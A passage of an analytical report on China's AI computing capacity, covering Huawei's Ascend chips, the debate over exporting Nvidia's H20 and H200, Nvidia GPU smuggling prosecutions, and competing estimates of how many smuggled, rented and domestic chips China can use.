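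McGuire had already granted Liao's main point, since the government's analysts assumed that linking chips didn't reduce their performance. He replied that "what matters is how many racks can you make". If Huawei had put all 653,000 of its 910Cs from 2025 into CloudMatrix systems, it would have had about 1,700 systems, with the combined computing power of about 200,000 of the Nvidia chips in the GB200 rack. Nvidia made four to five million chips that year. Linking chips can therefore give one Chinese data centre a competitive machine, but it doesn't increase the number of chips Huawei can make.

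### Software and training

Patel rated Huawei's software above that of AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and called its software engineers arguably as good as Nvidia's. But Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI also judges CANN, Huawei's software for programming the chips, to be years behind CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent.

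Training on Ascend chips had made some progress by 2026. Huawei said its processors had played a part in training DeepSeek's V4, though Quartz (2026) notes that outsiders don't know how large a part. A Huawei-led team also reported post-training a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on at least 1,000 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware. Post-training refines an existing model, so this doesn't show that Ascend chips can train one from scratch.

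Tom's Hardware notes that DeepSeek's 60 percent figure for the 910C came from inference tests. McGuire cites it as evidence about training, where the failed R2 run suggests the chip does worse.

### Whether to sell the H20 and H200

Nvidia's case for selling to China starts from Huang's claim that China will find enough computing power anyway, so a ban would mainly affect whose chips Chinese companies learn to use. Liao writes that most would still pick Nvidia if they could, because its chips are more efficient and easier to program. Under a ban, they have to test Ascend, retrain their engineers on CANN and report its faults, which gives Huawei the customers it needs to improve. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia built much of its own software lead through this kind of feedback. On this view, a ban deprives China of some chips for a few years and leaves the United States with a lasting competitor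 that could eventually sell abroad as well.

McGuire answered that exports wouldn't take customers from Huawei, because Beijing can guarantee the sale of every chip Huawei makes and allow Nvidia chips "on top". He estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make on its own in a single year until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has more than six times the processing power of an H20. McGuire thought China had turned down the H20 to bargain for better chips, and SemiAnalysis suspected the same.

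McGuire has the stronger argument about short-run sales, since Huawei was limited by memory supply rather than demand. But his answer doesn't address how much Chinese engineers learn by working with Ascend. If Nvidia's chips are scarce, good engineers will spend more of their time making Ascend work, whether or not Huawei could have sold the chips anyway. SemiAnalysis took a middle position and would let better Nvidia chips into China only once Chinese companies could ship comparable chips in volume.

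### The Ascend 950 in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output nearly doubled in 2026, to 1.5 million chips, although SemiAnalysis had predicted a fall. Half of these are a version of the new Ascend 950 that has no HBM and probably uses slower, cheaper memory. Huawei intends it for processing users' prompts, a stage of inference that depends less on memory speed than generating the answer does. About 510,000 more use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, close to what SemiAnalysis had said the domestic supply would allow. SemiAnalysis hadn't expected Huawei to respond to the shortage by designing a chip without HBM.

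The new chip is slower at arithmetic than the 910C, as McGuire had pointed out based on Huawei's own plans. Epoch AI estimates that it is equivalent to about half an H100, and that Huawei's total output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

DeepSeek is nonetheless using it for real customers. On 1 December 2026 the company published figures from two hours of running its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950s, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. The first token typically came after 277 milliseconds, partly because DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input. The rest followed at roughly 138 tokens a second for each user. DeepSeek also released the software under an open licence, so other companies can run their own models on Ascend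 with code that its engineers have already tuned. The same code runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

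## Smuggled Nvidia GPUs and China's total computing power

Chinese companies that can't get enough good Ascend chips can look for Nvidia chips that the United States doesn't allow into China. In August 2025, ChinaTalk interviewed Steve Burke about his three-hour documentary on the smuggling of those chips. Burke runs Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel that reviews computer hardware. He wanted to follow a GPU (the kind of chip Nvidia sells for both gaming and AI) from supplier to user, so he looked for someone at each stage who would talk on camera.

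The user was Vinci Chow, an academic at the Chinese University of Hong Kong who had three or four A100s for teaching. Burke also found two middlemen in China. One, a sole trader called Vincent, sold whatever made money and didn't know which cards were banned. A supplier in the United States bought cards there and got them to China. He was the only person Burke met who seemed to be clearly breaking the law.

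A repair shop in China fixed broken graphics cards and added memory to make them more useful for AI. Burke realised only while editing that such shops affect the supply of GPUs. The processor rarely fails, and the part that fails may cost three cents, so a cheap repair can keep a banned chip in use.

Burke says the biggest machines he saw were Grace Blackwell systems, Nvidia's large AI servers, at a testing firm in Taiwan. When he asked where they were going, staff told him that a client would have them sent on to China after the tests. The firm didn't let him film that room, so viewers have to rely on his account.

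Schneider pointed out that bringing these chips into China breaks no Chinese law, because the ban is American. Selling them there is also legal. Vincent said that what Washington wanted to control was none of China's business. The trade's legality in China helps explain why traders would talk to a foreign journalist, and it makes enforcement harder. Schneider contrasted the trade with fentanyl, which American police pursue in the United States, where people buy it. Once a GPU reaches China, the police there have no reason to look for it.

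Schneider thought there must be "an enormous iceberg" beneath what Burke had filmed. The film shows that the trade exists and that some people in it hardly hide. But it can't show how large the trade is, because Burke needed people who were willing to appear, and someone moving thousands of servers has more to lose by appearing than Vincent does. Four A100s have little more computing power than one H100, so it would take about 80,000 users like Chow to account for 100,000 H100e.

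### Nvidia's denials

According to Schneider, Nvidia once said in blog posts that nobody was smuggling GPUs. Jensen Huang argued that a Grace Blackwell system was too big to fit in anyone's pocket, but Burke replied that it fits in a crate.

Nvidia's better argument is that smuggled data centres are a bad investment. A spokesperson told Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure" because Nvidia provides no service or support for such systems. This is plausible for a cluster of thousands of chips, where parts often fail and a shop that can replace a capacitor on one card may not be able to fix a rack of linked servers.

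The high prices of smuggled chips suggest that buyers expect them to work, although prices don't show how well the chips run. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one set of deals, hardware worth about $50 million sold for more than $103 million.

Nvidia's denials became harder to accept in August 2026, when Taiwan indicted nine people over forged documents that allegedly covered up illegal server exports to China. The nine included a senior manager at Nvidia, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

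Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites accounted for about 86,000. Nvidia says it investigated and "debunked" the claim that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed also denies the claim and points to inspections by Nvidia and by US and Malaysian officials, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026).

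The US Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed as of 16 November 2026, and Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The departments announced no charges. Singapore's police had found no offence, though investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

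Nvidia's assurances about Megaspeed are also less credible since Jensen Huang acknowledged an intimate relationship with Alice Huang, who used to run it. Reuters' *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang got entangled in a China chip and spy* (2026) reported on 12 November that he is stepping down. Nvidia says it has no reason to believe its secrets were compromised.

### The larger cases

| Case | Period | Amount | Status in late 2026 |
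|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | Nov 2023 to Feb 2025 | about $390 million | Five people and six companies charged |
| *Financial Times* investigation | Apr to Jul 2025 | over $1 billion | Press finding, not a court case |
| Hao Global, Texas | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | at least $160 million | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| Supermicro, New York | 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion | One defendant pleaded guilty, one denies the charges, one hasn't appeared |

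Adding up these amounts would be a mistake because some include chips that never reached China. The *Financial Times* figure may also include some of the servers in the Supermicro case, since the periods overlap and black-market dealers favoured Supermicro's machines.

The Singapore charges are mainly about lying to suppliers. Executives of the Aperia Group allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The servers then went to Malaysia. Prosecutors can win that case without showing where the chips ended up. Epoch AI puts the purchases at $250 million for Aperia and $140 million for another defendant, Li Ming. Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, pleaded not guilty in July (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). In November, prosecutors charged a fifth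 person, Shi Bingzhe, who was a director or executive of two companies that bought 917 servers from Aperia (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips fraud*).

The total value cited in the Texas case covers chips that Alan Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth, less than a third of the total, reached China, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

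In the Supermicro case, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers ended up in China, but they give a firm number only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there.

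Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the company isn't a defendant and says its current leaders didn't know about the scheme. The indictment also alleges that the group deceived both Supermicro's auditors and a US government inspector. If so, a clean inspection is weaker evidence than Megaspeed suggests.

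Some smuggling schemes fail. Gerut describes a US case in which three people allegedly ordered 750 servers, worth $170 million, and a company's compliance checks stopped the order. But new cases keep appearing. Constantin mentions a California man whom prosecutors charged around the start of October 2026 with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

### How many chips got through

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100e) | 90 percent range |
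|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year and got about 140,000 chips. The H100e figure in the table is lower because Epoch AI assumes about a third of those chips were older A100s.

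ChinaTalk's estimate comes from its analyst Aqib Zakaria, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, but the year must be 2026, because Zakaria discusses the Supermicro charges of March 2026.

Zakaria took CNAS's 140,000 chips for 2024 and counted each as one H100e. For 2025 he ran a simulation 200,000 times, each time drawing a random value for each unknown from a plausible range. The median was 312,000, which brings the total for the two years to 452,000. Converting the A100s properly would lower that total to about 415,000. Before the Supermicro indictment, the same simulation had produced an estimate of 240,000 for 2025, so the indictment raised that year's estimate by 30 percent.

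Epoch AI estimated the total from chips that went missing outside China, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e, and from sellers inside China, which gave 700,000. It then combined the two estimates. For the seller-based estimate, it used CNAS's range for the number of sellers in 2024 and, for most of the period, CNAS's range for how much each one sold. It also allowed for buyers who don't use a reseller.

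The agreement between Zakaria's and Epoch AI's figures is only weak evidence for either, because both rely partly on CNAS's guesses about the Chinese market and use the same *Financial Times* report and the same indictment. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, both later estimates are wrong in the same direction.

Epoch AI's count of missing chips is more independent of CNAS, but it depends heavily on two cases. The allegations it lists total about 282,000 H100e, including 141,000 from Supermicro and 111,000 from Megaspeed. Epoch AI therefore discounts the list, and its model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

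The next step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

total smuggled = chips seen ÷ share of smuggling detected

If investigators have seen 100,000 chips, a detection rate of 80 percent implies a total of 125,000. At 25 percent the total is 400,000, and at 10 percent it is a million. Epoch AI uses 25 percent as its central value and 10 to 80 percent as its range, though the upper end is 60 percent in one of its notes.

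A rough calculation shows how this produces Epoch AI's result. If three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, and the allegations as a whole are a fifth too high, the 282,000 shrinks to about 150,000. Dividing that by 25 percent gives about 600,000, not far from Epoch AI's 530,000.

The 25 percent detection rate is the weakest number in the calculation. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where detection rates are about 25 and 33 percent. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching one repeat offender exposes years of earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't narrow the range of estimates much. They still run from smuggling being a secondary source of chips for China to it supplying more than half of the country's computing power.

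### Two counts of China's total

Zakaria's estimate of smuggling was one part of a larger count, which covered every AI chip that Chinese companies owned or could rent.

| Source of chips | Median (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
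| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

By this count, China could use about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, and it had smuggled in roughly as much as it had bought legally. Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the computing power from Chinese-designed chips, although TSMC made many of the dies.

A reader of the article pointed to a possible check, a speech in which a Chinese government official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria found inside China, but if it counts 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000.

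A day after Zakaria's article, ChinaTalk published a second count by Nick Corvino, who estimated how much computing China's AI services and developers need. Corvino arrived at 2.8 million H100e too, and says that neither author had seen the other's number. (Corvino gives Zakaria's total as 2.7 million, but the parts add up to 2.8.)

Corvino first estimated that answering users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running non-stop. Chips that serve users are busy perhaps 55 percent of the time, so this requires about 431,000. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because others are in transit, newly installed or held in reserve:

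558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

That last step seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting for users or for the next training run. By Corvino's figures, on average about 237,000 chips are serving users and 34,000 are training models. Dividing their sum by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

The agreement between the two counts would mean little even without that problem. Corvino based the 20 percent figure largely on conversations, and the result would be 5.6 million at 10 percent or 1.9 million at 30 percent.

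### Renting chips abroad

Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of Zakaria's count. He added up the data centres where Chinese companies were known or thought to rent chips, chiefly a cluster that ByteDance uses in the Malaysian state of Johor, then multiplied the total to allow for data centres nobody had found. He asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, but none would tell him. Renting was generally legal at the time, before BIS's rule of November 2026.

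In the Burke interview, Schneider relayed an argument for renting China access to chips rather than exporting them. The transcript attributes it to a "Leonard Lerer", but Schneider almost certainly meant Heim, who had been on the show with Chris Miller. According to the argument, if Washington has decided to let China use advanced chips, it should keep them in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, where Chinese companies could still train their models. Outsiders could spot suspicious use there more easily than in western China, and the chips would be much easier to switch off in a crisis.

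Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This objection looks weak, because chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same building, and engineers in China only need to send in code and data and collect the results. One reader suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Burke similarly said that a company with a lot of data in China will still want its chips nearby, so renting won't end the demand for smuggled ones.

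Heim's argument depends more on whether anyone knows who is renting the chips. Zakaria wants a rule that would make cloud companies identify their customers, which the Biden administration proposed in January 2024 but didn't put into force. Without such a rule, officials can't tell which chips to switch off. And if the suspicions about Megaspeed are right, chips placed in Malaysia may not stay there.

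### Idle chips

While Chinese companies were smuggling and renting chips, many chips already in China sat idle. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* summarised and partly translated two articles on this from the Chinese outlets Caijing and TMTPost. According to TMTPost, customers used 560 million, or about a third, of the 1.7 billion chip-hours that China's AI data centres offered in the first half of 2024. In September 2024, renting Nvidia chips was cheaper in China than in the United States.

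Local governments and companies with no experience of AI had bought chips in the hope of easy profits. Some boasted of clusters of 10,000 GPUs. An Alibaba researcher called these clusters fake because the chips were spread across several data centres and couldn't work together. Others had all 10,000 in one building but split them between several models. Chips in state-run centres were often Chinese-made and harder to use. Demand had also fallen because many companies that rushed to build their own models in 2023 had given up by 2024.

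Cloud companies told Caijing that China had enough computing power for the moment but not for the long run, and some engineers expected the surplus to end by mid-2025. The idle chips were of limited use to a leading developer, which needs thousands of good chips in one place. Corvino similarly says that in 2026 China may have plenty of chips for serving users but needs the best it can get for its training clusters, including smuggled Blackwells.
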